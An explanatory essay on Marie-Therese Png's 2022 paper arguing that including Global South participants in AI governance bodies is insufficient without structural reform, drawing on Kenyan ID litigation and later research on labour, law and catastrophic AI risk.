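# Marie-Therese Png on the Global South in AI Governance

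## What is Png's paper, and why does it say inclusion is not enough?

*At the Tensions of South and North* (2022), by Marie-Therese Png, is a twelve-page paper about who makes the international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and whose problems those rules leave out. It appeared in the proceedings of FAccT, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, held in Seoul from 21 to 24 June. Its field is AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and negotiations people use to direct and restrain AI. By 2022 several international AI governance bodies had promised to bring in more participants from poorer countries. Png supports this but thinks it falls well short. She argues that a body can include delegates from Africa, Asia and Latin America while the same governments and companies still control the money, the agenda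 and the decisions, and AI does the same damage as before.

Png wrote the paper as a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, where she had been since October 2018. According to her institute profile, her research concerns the supply chains of the AI industry. She was also a Google DeepMind Scholar and, as a technology adviser in New York, led the design of the UN Secretary-General's digital cooperation office, with special attention to low- and middle-income states. The paper lists that office first among bodies with inclusion programmes, so Png is partly criticising a kind of work she has done herself. She also wrote a companion chapter with nearly the same title for the international politics section of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*.

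The ideas in Png's 2022 paper go back to *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), which proposed that AI researchers examine present-day practices in light of the history of colonialism. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the three contributed equally. They identified five areas where they saw colonial patterns continuing, including low-paid data labelling, the testing of unfinished software on people with weak legal protection, and international AI governance. The two pages on governance contain much of the 2022 argument in brief.

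### What Png means by South and North

The Global South usually means the poorer and mostly formerly colonised part of the world, and the Global North means the rich countries of Western Europe and North America. Png broadens both terms. Her Global North also includes the companies, standards bodies and military research funders that take part in rule-making alongside those governments. Her Global South includes people as well as countries. She borrows a definition from the literary scholar Anne Garland Mahler, for whom the South is wherever capitalism does harm. By this definition, there are "economic Souths in the geographic North" and rich enclaves in poor countries.

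Png acknowledges that the term "Global South" covers countries that differ in regime, wealth, ideology and interests, which limits how far they can act together. Some of their governments and writers hope that AI will let them skip stages of development, while others see a new form of colonial extraction. Dividing the world into North and South also overlooks marginalised groups inside wealthy states. Png never quite decides whether China belongs to the North or the South. It has a history of invasion by Western powers and standing in Third World politics, but it also has technology firms that compete with the American giants and growing influence over technical standards. She reports that some observers call China's digital investment abroad neocolonial and others call it a real alternative to Western domination, and she leaves the outcome open. Elsewhere in the paper, she groups China with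 Western Europe and North America as places where power over AI is concentrating.

Png keeps the term "Global South" for a political reason, which is that it gives very different people a common banner. Chinmayi Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, once used it on similar grounds. In *AI and the Global South*, she traced it from the older "Third World" to a plural concept that covers many kinds of disenfranchised groups. She has since dropped the term. On a 2023 panel, reported in CITAP's *AI governance for the majority world*, she explained that it mirrors the unfairness of world maps on which colonising countries look larger and more important. Her fellow panellist, Sareeta Amrute of the University of Washington, preferred "Majority World" because it centres the many people whom powerful institutions affect and silence. That name answers the objection about maps, but it doesn't settle where China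 belongs or whether a minister from a poor country speaks for the poor in it.

A seat for a government delegate includes "the South" if the term means countries, but it may include nobody new if the term means the people who are harmed.

### Who was writing the rules

Png cites two counts of documents to support the claim that rule-making was lopsided from the start. In one, published in *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Organisations in the United States had issued 20 of them and organisations in the United Kingdom 14, together more than a third. None came from an African or South American country independently of an international organisation. Jobin and colleagues worried that richer countries were shaping the debate at the expense of local knowledge and cultural pluralism, and Png says the visibility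 of their work helped prompt the drive for inclusion.

Jobin and colleagues accepted only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and they warn that their set may lean towards English. They could not have included a Brazilian guideline in Portuguese or a Chinese one in Chinese, and China is missing from their table. The zero for South America is therefore weaker evidence of an absence of guidelines than the zero for Africa, where many governments publish in English or French.

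Png also reports a starker gap, with 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks coming from Europe and North America and 1.4% from Africa. She took these figures in January 2021 from the *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, a database kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. They are now out of date. AlgorithmWatch last updated the inventory in April 2020, closed it to submissions in April 2024 and keeps it only as an archive. The database holds 167 guidelines, so 1.4% is about two documents. Most of the guidelines were voluntary codes, which are much weaker than "policy and governance frameworks" suggests. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020), a review of the collection for AlgorithmWatch, found practical enforcement mechanisms in only ten. Africa's near-absence from the inventory is therefore a sign of who took part in the discussion,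 but poor evidence about who had the power to decide.

A newer count, *Governance Gaps* (2025) from the Brazilian think tank Igarapé Institute, covers 734 AI policy instruments up to 2024. The Global South's share rose from 20% in 2017 to 38% in 2024, but only 15 of the 734 instruments, about 2%, came from Sub-Saharan Africa. The report classifies all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea as part of the South, so China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all contribute to the rise. The share would have to be recalculated without them to show whether poor countries are catching up. Even if they are, Png's main question would remain unanswered, because writing more national policies doesn't give a country more say over international ones.

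According to Png, the bodies that had taken up inclusion by 2022 were the UN's digital cooperation office, the Global Partnership on AI (a group of mostly rich governments, working here with Canada's development research centre), the OECD, UNESCO, the World Economic Forum and the engineers' association IEEE. Their programmes had names such as "AI for All" and "AI for Good", and Png calls them collectively "Inclusive AI governance". She objects that none had found an adequate way to correct imbalances of power, and that they seldom asked how those imbalances arose.

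### From a seat at the table to structural reform

The argument has three steps, and it is worth taking them slowly because the evidence behind each is of a different kind.

Inclusion can be procedural. An organisation can report a better regional balance of participants and change nothing else, and Png thinks that some do this for show. She borrows the word *gatopardismo* from the Bolivian sociologist Silvia Rivera Cusicanqui to describe the strategy of calling for revolutionary change while altering existing power only on the surface. It is hard to dispute that this can happen, but Png doesn't examine the membership, budget or decisions of any AI body to find out how often it does.

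Harms can persist even when inclusion is proportional, which Png calls the "paradox of participation". The harms she means range from the mining and labelling work behind AI systems to the dependence of whole countries on foreign infrastructure. The phrase and the key evidence come from development studies, chiefly Cleaver (1999). *Paradoxes of Participation* found "little evidence of the long-term effectiveness of participation" in improving the lives of the most vulnerable.

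Frances Cleaver's studies of village water supplies in Zimbabwe and Tanzania show how the paradox works in practice. In one Zimbabwean village, people had built their own school and set up clubs to earn income. Facing a severe water shortage, they started a fund for a windmill pump. Drought and low farm incomes kept the fund too small, the district council and the donors turned them down, and years later they were still travelling ten kilometres for water. They had participated actively, but they lacked money and influence over people who had it. Elsewhere in Zimbabwe, a project's talk of community "ownership" of water sources led to restrictions that fell hardest on the poorest residents. They had not paid or worked for the supply, so they didn't count as rightful users, and including some people had newly excluded others. Cleaver concluded that protecting vulnerable people must take far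 more than requiring that they sit on committees, because this doesn't address the wider causes of their position.

This is good evidence that participation can fail, but it applies to global AI bodies only by analogy, and the analogy is loose in at least one place. A state in an international negotiation can often refuse to sign, while a villager on a water committee can't block the donor's budget. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of the 2019 G20 summit, where India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to join the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows, because they did not see their concerns reflected in it. These three large Southern countries belonged to the G20 and were still presented with a text that left out their priorities, which is Png's point. But membership also let them publicly refuse to join, which a country outside the G20 could not do.

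Cleaver is also more careful than a short quotation suggests. She says she does not mean to deny the usefulness of people-centred development, and she accepts that some small-scale evidence shows participation makes projects more efficient. Her complaint about empowerment is largely that nobody had collected proper data on it after nearly two decades, which does not show that participation fails to empower people.

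Png concludes that the aim must be structural reform. Drawing on the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, she takes this to mean redistributing resources, the power to set agendas and the power to make decisions. A body could share one of these without the others. It could pay for delegates' travel and research but still choose the topics itself, or let them help set the agenda but not vote. Png argues that bringing Southern voices into the process "is only the first step", and that the next is for Southern governments, companies, scholars and civil society (organisations outside government and business) to help design their own part in it. She proposes three roles for them: challenging exclusionary rules, interpreting harms and supplying other ways of governing.

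Png says that Southern involvement is necessary but not sufficient for a fuller assessment of AI's risks. She gives no measure or threshold for judging when enough power has shifted, and one of her closing demands is that governance bodies themselves identify the mechanisms that would let them escape the paradox.

### Why well-meaning bodies miss the problem

Png calls the intention of the officials who run inclusion programmes "perhaps genuine", but argues that the history of the institutions they work through keeps producing the inequality they want to cure. This is called coloniality, a concept from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano. It refers to the inequalities that outlasted direct colonial rule, in who holds authority and wealth and in whose knowledge counts. Applied to AI governance, the idea is that a committee can invite a Kenyan expert in good faith and still treat European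 definitions of harm, privacy or progress as neutral, so that the expert's view is treated as a local exception.

Png's main example is law. Global rules for AI would rest on international law, and she draws on Third World Approaches to International Law, a school associated with the legal scholar Antony Anghie. Its members hold that central concepts of international law took shape under colonial rule and still reflect it. If that is right, AI rules built on those concepts can pass on old advantages even when every state takes part as an equal. Png infers that AI bodies should keep asking what a legal system permits as well as what it forbids, and should draw on several legal traditions (she mentions Hindu, Muslim, African and Chinese law) instead of assuming one universal standard. In this part of the paper, she does not trace a particular AI rule to a colonial doctrine and show whom it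 disadvantages, and a sceptical lawyer would want at least one such case.

She then turns to the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular label, much used by the World Economic Forum, for the economic change that AI and related technologies are supposed to bring. Png cites an estimate that AI could add about $13 trillion to world output by 2030, but she objects that the label's promoters leave out the history. The First Industrial Revolution drew on labour, knowledge and raw materials that European powers took from their colonies, and countries that industrialised early kept the lead in trade and technology. A fourth revolution that builds on the earlier three would by default benefit the same parties, and Png already sees this pattern in the use of cheap Southern labour to prepare AI's training data. The Igarapé Institute quotes another forecast that supports her on the distribution of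 gains, with only $1.7 trillion of up to $15.7 trillion reaching the Global South by 2030. Such forecasts are rough, and an unequal split does not by itself show that colonial history caused it.

### How well the argument holds

Png synthesises other people's work, citing around 150 books, articles and reports. The paper has no methods section, and she reports no interviews, dataset or systematic literature search. She also doesn't explain how she chose her sources, most of which share her critical outlook. This is normal for a conceptual paper. A synthesis can show that an argument is coherent and that many Southern scholars make it, but not how common the paradox of participation is among AI bodies or whether bodies with more Southern members do any better.

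Some material in the paper supports a more hopeful view of inclusion. Png insists that the South was never merely peripheral to world politics, and cites historians of the United Nations who credit Southern states with shaping global norms, especially during decolonisation. Those states did much of that work inside institutions that others had largely designed. If membership helped them then, it might help now, even before deeper reform.

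The causal claim is the weakest part of Png's argument. She offers coloniality as a partial explanation of the gap between Northern and Southern views of AI, but she doesn't compare it with simpler explanations. Rich countries may write most of the rules because they have more officials to write them, markets too big for companies to leave, or more computing power. The Igarapé Institute's numbers fit this reading quite well. The leading places for AI investment (the United States, China, Europe and the United Kingdom) account for 457 of its 734 policy instruments, and the institute cites a UN finding that none of the world's top hundred computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. China also fits poorly with a colonial explanation. Foreign powers invaded it and it was poor within living memory, but it now sets standards for others, apparently because it grew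 large and technically strong.

Defenders of the coloniality explanation can reasonably reply that income and computing power don't really compete with it. Dependency theory, which Mohamed and colleagues discuss, treats present poverty as partly a product of colonial rule. If colonial rule made a country poor and poverty then kept it out of AI governance discussions, a study that controls for income will wrongly suggest that colonial rule doesn't matter. A fair test would look for differences that income can't explain. It could check whether poor countries that escaped long colonial rule, such as Ethiopia, get a better hearing than equally poor former colonies, or whether rich former colonies such as Singapore still find their priorities off the agenda. Png doesn't attempt such a test. Two years earlier, she and her co-authors had warned against grand historical narratives and simple North/South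 binaries, and had recommended economic analysis as one corrective. The 2022 paper uses economic writing on trade, patents and infrastructure, but always to support the historical account.

The choice between these explanations has practical consequences. If Southern countries lack influence only because they lack money and computers, then funding, training and shared data centres should give them real influence under the existing rules. If Png is right about law and agenda-setting, they could receive all of that and others would still set the agenda.

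## Which harms does the paper say are neglected, and what roles does it propose?

Png expects AI governance would have a different agenda if Southern countries helped set it. She describes Northern discussion of risk as ranging from biased and unexplainable decisions to autonomous weapons and runaway AI. She keeps these concerns and adds four groups of harms that Southern scholars and campaigners write about. Most of these harms arise while companies are building AI systems, or from the terms on which poorer countries obtain those systems. The neglect is not total, since Png herself cites a European Parliament report that mentions damage from mining.

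### Four groups of neglected harms

**Dependence on foreign infrastructure, standards and patents.** Png's most concrete example comes from a 2020 study of Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple by Fernanda Rosa and Janice Hauge. Large platforms keep copies of their content on servers around the world, so a video doesn't have to cross an ocean each time someone watches it. Local internet providers reach those servers by connecting their networks to the platform's at interconnection points. Rosa and Hauge found that these points are mostly in the North. Southern providers without one nearby pay more for access, while the data that earn the platforms money flow north.

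Png also reports from the study that more than twice as many Southern as Northern countries have no interconnection point. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because, by her figure, the South's main coalitions represent two-thirds of the UN's members. Southern countries therefore outnumber the rest by about two to one, and would outnumber them on almost any list of countries that lack something. The share of countries in each group without a point, or the extra cost per user, would be better evidence.

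Foreign telecom companies own most of Africa's submarine cables, fibre networks and data centres, and many African countries keep sensitive data about their people on servers abroad, for example in Ireland. Southern countries also adopt technical standards from European and international bodies, and patent fees can make it too expensive to adapt a technology to local conditions. Png proposes digital sovereignty, in which a country owns its infrastructure and controls its data. She also cites two scholars of Indian data policy who ask whose sovereignty this would be, since a state and an indigenous people within it may both claim the same data.

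**Extraction of data and minerals.** According to Png, technology companies bring as many apps and services as possible into poorer countries to gather data, then profit from it elsewhere. AI hardware also needs metals, and mining them damages land and often brings violence to nearby indigenous communities. Png also includes as extraction the fuel and water that data centres use, and the contracts under which Microsoft, Google and Amazon have helped oil and gas companies extract more.

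Using one word for data and minerals hides the fact that exported cobalt leaves a country while copied data stay where they were. When data are collected, people lose privacy and the country loses income and a chance to build its own firms. Taxes or privacy law could address some of these losses without stopping collection. It is also hard to tell how much of the mining is due to AI. The European Parliament report deals with the nickel, cobalt and graphite in batteries for cars and phones, and predicts only that AI will probably increase demand.

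Companies sometimes test early versions of software where the law gives people little protection, which Png calls beta testing. The company learns from mistakes that harm the local population. Her main example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used its election analytics in Kenya and Nigeria before Western democracies. Imported finished products can also cause harm, since a system trained on North American traffic or health records may go wrong in Central America, Africa or Asia.

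Kenya has since passed the Data Protection Act of 2019, and its High Court has applied it to a foreign organisation. In May 2025 the court ordered the Worldcoin Foundation to delete the iris and facial data it had collected from Kenyans. According to allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Orders Worldcoin to Delete Kenyans' Biometric Data*, the judge found that the foundation had not carried out the impact assessment the Act requires, and that people's consent was invalid because the foundation had induced it with cryptocurrency. Worldcoin was collecting data rather than testing unfinished software, but it exploited the same weakness Png describes. The order still came after the data had been collected, and the judge had to quash approvals the project had already obtained.

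**Low-paid data labelling.** Many AI systems learn from images and text that people labelled by hand. Png says that companies hire people to do this work through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, often in countries with low wages and limited labour law. She says that some employers have withheld pay, but acknowledges that the platforms provide jobs.

Recent fieldwork suggests the problem has persisted. Rahman and Sultana (2025), in *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh's platform economy between May 2024 and August 2025, 15 of whom did data annotation. Interviewees described low and unreliable pay. They also said clients made them sign non-disclosure agreements, barred them from showing finished work in their portfolios and sometimes threatened to sue if they claimed credit. This harm is missing from Png's list, and workers who can't show past work will struggle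 to get better-paid work. Yet many interviewees saw platform work as a prestigious technology job, and the Bangladeshi state promotes it as a path to development. The researchers recruited through training centres, NGOs, social media and referrals, so they can't say how common each problem is. But a ban on outsourcing would harm some of the people it was meant to help, and the government would probably oppose it.

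### Three roles for Southern actors

Png wants governance bodies to formally recognise the three roles she proposes, so that Southern participants do more than comment on other people's plans.

The first role is to challenge rules that exclude. Southern states have long contested trade agreements, patent law and international law, and activists have sued governments, campaigned for moratoriums on facial recognition and reverse-engineered algorithms. Png regards such opposition as a proper part of governance that officials should expect and make room for.

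A second role is to interpret harms with the authority of having experienced them. Png thinks the officials and executives who now define AI's harms seldom experience them. Her example is South Africa's Smart ID card, which reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to separate people by race. A privacy expert who checked only the card's encryption would miss this association. Png also says that people at the site of a harm are the ones who understand the solution. That is a stronger claim, because someone can know exactly what a system has done to them without knowing which technical or legal change would stop it.

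Southern actors can also offer other ways to govern. Here Png borrows a scheme from Stefania Milan, a scholar of social movements, who sorts activism by whether it works inside, outside or beyond the institutions that hold power.

| Where | What Png has in mind | Examples she gives |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | Co-governance, in which affected communities share decisions, and ways to hold officials to account | Participatory budgeting and police reform in countries including Brazil, Mexico, India and the United States |
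| Outside | Coalitions of Southern states, and movements for technological independence | The Group of 77, the Non-Aligned Movement, the proposed Non-Aligned Technology Movement |
| Beyond | Grassroots resistance and locally built alternatives | Counter-surveillance, free software, data that local communities collect and own |

The work inside institutions has the best evidence. Png cites research showing that some co-governance programmes made officials more accountable by giving citizens direct access to state institutions. These programmes ran within countries, where a government could grant that access itself. Global bodies don't answer to voters, a parliament or independent courts, so Png relies on civil society to monitor them, and complains that AI initiatives often ask such groups to contribute unpaid.

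The label "outside" fits the Group of 77 only loosely, since the group bargains as a bloc within the UN. It better fits the Non-Aligned Technology Movement. Ulises Mejias, a critic of what he calls data colonialism, proposed the movement in 2020 as a way for developing countries to move from technologies that deepen their dependence to ones that support self-determination. Png's examples of action beyond institutions are mostly small and local. She hopes they can serve as blueprints but doesn't track whether any of them grew.

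### The roles in a Kenyan court case

Png mentions a lawsuit against Kenya's National Integrated Identity Management System, known as Huduma Namba, as an example of conflict between a Southern government and its citizens. She gives the case one sentence, based on an April 2019 blog post, and doesn't report the two major rulings that came out before her paper. Those rulings make the case a much better test of her proposal.

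A 2018 Kenyan law set up a single register of all citizens and registered foreigners. It allowed officials to collect fingerprints, iris patterns, DNA and the GPS coordinates of people's homes. People would need a number from the register to use services such as education, housing and healthcare. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a Kenyan minority, objected that registration required identity papers that Nubians already had trouble getting, because officers could demand extra proof of nationality from them. Trouble getting those papers would now also mean trouble getting every public service. The forum sued in February 2019, alongside the Kenya Human Rights Commission and the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights.

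The case partly worked as a challenge to the rules. In the High Court of Kenya's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020), three judges struck down the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates. They ruled that the rest could go ahead only once the state had enacted a comprehensive regulatory framework. The government had run its registration drive before the ruling. Cullen (2020), in *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*, put the number of people on the database at almost 40 million.

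The petitioners had less success in getting the court to accept their own interpretation of the harm. The Nubian Rights Forum saw discrimination as the main injury, and pointed out that an African children's rights committee had found in 2011 that Kenya violated the rights of Nubian children. The judges accepted much of the argument about privacy but rejected the claim of discrimination. They reasoned that the new law treated Nubians like everyone else, and that any difficulty in getting the older documents belonged in a case about the older statutes. They acknowledged that people without papers or with poor fingerprints might be left out, and wanted regulations to deal with this, but didn't think it made the system unconstitutional. Northern control of the agenda can't be the whole explanation for this outcome, because the people who bore the harm presented it in their own words and a Southern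 court applying a Southern constitution still gave priority to privacy.

The case also shows people in the Global South cooperating without a coalition of states. The forum's technical witness was Anand Venkatanarayanan, an Indian security expert who had given evidence in India's Supreme Court against Aadhaar, the country's biometric system. He explained that a computer never finds a perfect match between two fingerprint scans, so someone has to decide how similar they must be to count as a match. If the threshold is too strict, a person whose fingerprints have changed with age can register twice. If it is too loose, the system wrongly matches a new applicant to someone already on the register and rejects the application. The judges still held that biometric data were necessary to the system.

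The lasting result within institutions was a legal procedure, the assessment of risks to people's data before the state processes them. The government announced the launch of its Huduma cards in November 2020, and Katiba Institute, a group that litigates over Kenya's constitution, went to court again. In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), a High Court judge quashed the launch and ordered the state to carry out this assessment first. The government later replaced Huduma Namba with a similar scheme called Maisha Namba. Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports that the court halted the new scheme in December 2023, also for lack of an impact assessment. The Nubian Rights Forum was again among the challengers.

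This time the state won. The court let the cards go ahead in early 2024 and paused them that July in another case. It lifted the pause in August, reasoning that stopping registration was immediately harming very large numbers of people, according to Walter (2024) in *Court overturns orders blocking Maisha Namba rollout*. By July 2026 the government had issued 1.7 million cards, according to Diarra (2026) in *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards*. Seven years of lawsuits had slowed the state and held it accountable for how it handled data, but Kenya still got a national digital identity system.

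### Who speaks for the South?

The Kenyan government and the Nubian Rights Forum are both Southern actors in Png's sense, but they wanted opposite things. Organisations outside government were also split, with four joining the case in support of the petitioners and five, including the Terror Victims Support Initiative, supporting the state. A global AI body that wanted to hear from Kenya would have had to choose among them, and the usual choice is the government. Png's support for digital sovereignty adds to this difficulty. Moving data from Ireland to Nairobi would reduce Kenya's dependence on foreign companies, but it would give more control to the authority the Nubian petitioners feared.

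In February 2025 President William Ruto scrapped the extra vetting of identity card applicants in Kenya's border counties. According to People Daily's *IDs: Ruto's High-Stakes Gamble in Border Areas*, the vetting had targeted Nubians, Somalis and Arabs, among others. Ending it came closer to addressing the Nubians' original grievance than either major ruling on Huduma Namba. Ruto may have been motivated as much by votes as by rights. Too (2025), in *Ruto scraps 60-year old vetting requirement for Northern Kenya ID applicants*, notes that observers saw the decision as a bid for a new bloc of voters before the 2027 election.

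People from the affected groups disagree about what the decree achieved. Yusuf Refigah Noah, a Nubian political operative quoted in The Standard's *Citizenship for sale*, said that Ruto had "finally made us feel like Kenyans". Herding communities in Kilifi County complained that officials were still vetting them rigorously despite the president's directive, as Okwembah reports in *Pastoralist communities in Kilifi decry discrimination in issuance of IDs*. Kujenga Amani's *Will Scrapping Vetting Heal the Wounds* (2025) describes how earlier presidents brought politicians from the north-east into the cabinet and high office but left the vetting of ordinary Somali Kenyans unchanged. This is the paradox of participation inside a Southern state.

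Png writes that the aspirations of governments and citizens often diverge and that the tension between them needs strategic attention, but she gives no rule for settling it. One could give governments and affected groups separate seats, or let the people most exposed to a system veto it. Both options have drawbacks, because an elected government can claim a mandate that a campaign group lacks, while a minority may need protection from that mandate. Her commitment to co-governance suggests that she would give affected communities a share in the decision, but she doesn't say how large a share, or what should happen when they disagree among themselves. She also doesn't specify any seats, voting rules or budgets for the global bodies she wants to reform.

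Png responds to the demand for such details by saying that the roles "must be co-constructed with Global South actors". This makes some sense, since a scholar at Oxford who assigned the roles in advance would be doing what she criticises others for. But somebody still has to decide who takes part in negotiating the roles, and if existing institutions and national governments decide, groups like the Nubian Rights Forum could be left out from the start.

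Png's conclusion calls on governance bodies to take three steps:

1. Analyse the history and geopolitics behind present inequalities, including the coloniality of international law.
2. Work out roles together with Southern actors, so that they have a substantive part in governance.
3. Identify procedures that guard against the paradox of participation and correct imbalances of power within institutions.

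A body could commission the historical analysis without giving anything up, but its most powerful members would lose some control if it shared roles and corrected imbalances. Png doesn't explain what would make them agree to that.

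## How have other researchers used or disputed the argument?

OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, had recorded 65 works citing Png's paper by April 2026. Thirteen came out in 2023, 19 in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 13 in the first months of 2026, so interest in the paper is still growing. But a citation counts the same whether a writer tests Png's argument or only lists her among several other names. The count also doesn't show whether officials read her, and it can miss writers who cite her companion chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* instead, as some do.

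### What citing authors take from the paper

Rahman and Sultana, who interviewed platform workers in Bangladesh, mention Png twice, each time in a group of sources about labour. They don't discuss international bodies or her three roles, but they reach a similar conclusion from their own evidence. One worker borrowed an American friend's identity and bank details, worked through the friend's computer, and earned far more than he could have with a Bangladeshi profile. They argue that consulting workers about platform rules won't change much unless workers can also appeal against decisions and independent auditors can check how platforms rank people. This is Png's distinction between inclusion and structural reform applied to a company, with more specific remedies than hers.

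Vincent Obia, a media scholar at the University of Sheffield, relies on Png more heavily. In *The politics of locationality*, Obia (2025) argues that influence over AI's rules depends on where the big AI companies have their headquarters, which leaves African countries with little. He cites Png's Handbook chapter three times, most importantly after noting that Senegal was the only African member of the Global Partnership on AI. He admits that it is unclear what influence African members have in such bodies, but says that inclusion is "usually performative" and cites Png in support. Her conference paper raises the suspicion that some bodies include people for show, but doesn't measure how often they do, and Obia offers no new evidence that this is usual.

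Obia adds evidence about industry. He merged three listings into a single list of 234 large AI companies, of which 171 were American, 14 Indian and none African. In a separate database, Africa had 157 of 250,224 AI patents, or about 0.06%, although his article gives a figure roughly ten thousand times smaller.

Obia's evidence that companies govern their products by the law of their home country is weaker. He compares the terms of five companies or models, but Alibaba puts its model Qwen under the law of Singapore, not China, and the user agreement he attributes to Google's Gemini belongs to a cryptocurrency exchange also called Gemini. A clause about where customers can sue also doesn't show whose values shaped a product. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, is a better example because it refused to answer his question about Tiananmen Square and referred to the laws it operates under.

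Obia proposes that African countries build up their own AI industries until they have a similar advantage, whereas Png wants to change who makes the decisions even while the industry stays where it is. If Obia is right about where influence comes from, giving African states more votes would achieve little until they also had companies, chips and engineers.

Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025) treat the legal side of Png's argument more fully in *TWAILing AI Governance*. They write in the tradition of Third World Approaches to International Law, on which Png also draws. They don't name her in their text, so the overlap may owe more to the shared tradition than to her influence. They also describe legal mechanisms that her paper lacks. Bilateral investment treaties protect foreign companies against new laws that would reduce their profits, and World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on intellectual property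 favour companies that already own the technology. Either could deter a poor country from regulating how foreign companies use its people's data.

The essay is less convincing on whether this has happened. Its main example is Free Basics, a Facebook programme that offered Africans free internet access and collected data about them, but Effoduh and Mudeyi don't identify a treaty that stopped any government from restricting it. Obia reports that at least 16 African countries have laws requiring companies to keep certain data within the country, but that there is barely any evidence of enforcement. Those governments were free to legislate, but they seem to have lacked the inspectors, money or will to make companies comply.

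Effoduh and Mudeyi want international law to recognise data sovereignty, African states to cooperate more closely on AI, and a UN treaty to redistribute authority over AI governance. These demands resemble two of Png's roles, challenging exclusionary rules and offering alternatives. But Obia, like Rahman and Sultana, takes up Png's diagnosis without building on the roles. A few works can't represent all 65, though it would be unsurprising if her complaint about inclusion had been taken up more widely than her proposal, which she left unfinished.

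### The case from catastrophic risk

Researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe have made their own case for involving the Global South. Png mentions runaway AI only once, citing a 2005 work by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and treats it as a Northern concern. It is no longer clearly a Northern concern, since some of the people who write about it belong to the ILINA Program, a research group with links to Strathmore University in Nairobi.

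Three of them, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, dispute the assumption that only the United States, China and Europe can affect the risk. They make four claims:

1. Companies or governments could train highly capable AI in Southern countries, using national supercomputers or commercial data centres.
2. Companies may keep depending on Southern workers to rate models' answers, which is part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.
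3. Developers in countries such as India and Singapore could adapt openly released models into more dangerous ones.
4. Southern states have changed international rules before, so they could strengthen or weaken rules on AI.

The first three claims depend on how companies built AI in 2023. The paper uses ten megawatts as the minimum size of data centre for training the most capable models, which is now far too low. It also counts an Amazon site in South Africa as big enough because a ten-megawatt solar farm supplied it, but the size of a solar farm doesn't tell you how much power the building uses. The evidence is better for India, where Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of capacity.

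The fourth claim has held up better because it is based on history. The WTO's TRIPS agreement required countries to protect patents, including those on medicines, for at least 20 years. During the HIV epidemic, African states and their allies asked for a special meeting on access to medicines. In 2001, WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration, which confirmed that governments could license other companies to make a patented drug without the owner's consent. Countries without drug factories didn't get permission to import the copies until 2003, and then had to meet administrative conditions.

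At Doha, poor countries won a real change at the WTO without first restructuring it, which counts against a strong reading of Png. But they were full members, which put them in a much stronger position than countries invited as guests to a summit run by others.

Abungu and colleagues cite Png once, for the idea that Southern countries could offer the rest of the world useful examples of governance. They don't pursue the idea because they consider it outside their subject.

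Shortly before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Sumaya Nur Adan made the diplomatic case to officials in rich countries for including the Global South. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* first acknowledges that exclusive meetings have advantages. Small groups agree faster, a few countries host nearly all the leading companies, and rules written by a few countries can spread to others. For example, the OECD's minimum corporate tax eventually gained the support of more than 130 countries.

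Adan replies that AI capabilities spread too, so a regime that leaves out most countries will probably fail in the end. A single country that let people publish software for designing biological weapons could endanger everyone. Involving Southern states early would make them more likely to stay committed and less likely to join a rival coalition led by China. They also have expertise that the North lacks, and Adan thinks it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that will affect it deeply.

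To show the danger of exclusion, Adan cites the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which seem to have faltered partly because outsiders distrusted them. Two failures don't outweigh her own examples of exclusive rules that spread, and she doesn't explain why those rules spread while these agreements faltered.

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) address the South itself in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper written for the Canadian think tank CIGI. They describe six dangers: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the subordination of Southern cultures, and mass death caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals. They doubt that national laws could do much about models that people reach over the internet, so they urge Southern governments to appoint expert study groups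 and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western states while the technology is still in development.

The CIGI paper excludes Singapore from the Global South, although it was one of the main examples in the paper Abungu co-wrote a year earlier. Without Singapore, the argument that Southern countries have technical influence depends even more on India.

### Owed, useful, or both?

The two camps agree on more than their different vocabularies suggest. Png and Adan both think a small group of rich countries shouldn't settle the agenda before everyone else joins. The CIGI paper doesn't cite Png, but it draws on decolonial studies to explain why AI trained on Western data and judgements could crowd out other cultures. Its warning about economic dependence is also close to her views.

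Png and Abungu and colleagues differ over which harms should come first. Png starts with people whom the AI industry already affects, such as miners and data labellers. In the CIGI paper, Abungu and colleagues insist that a general concern with AI isn't enough and that governments must give specific attention to systems more capable than those of 2024. A large country can do both, but a ministry with three AI specialists may have to choose, and Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that expertise and money are scarce.

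Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, try to soften this choice by presenting safety spending as support for long-term development. That may be true of secure computer systems or good testing, which also protect today's users. It is harder to believe of international limits on AI when a poor country hopes AI will make it richer.

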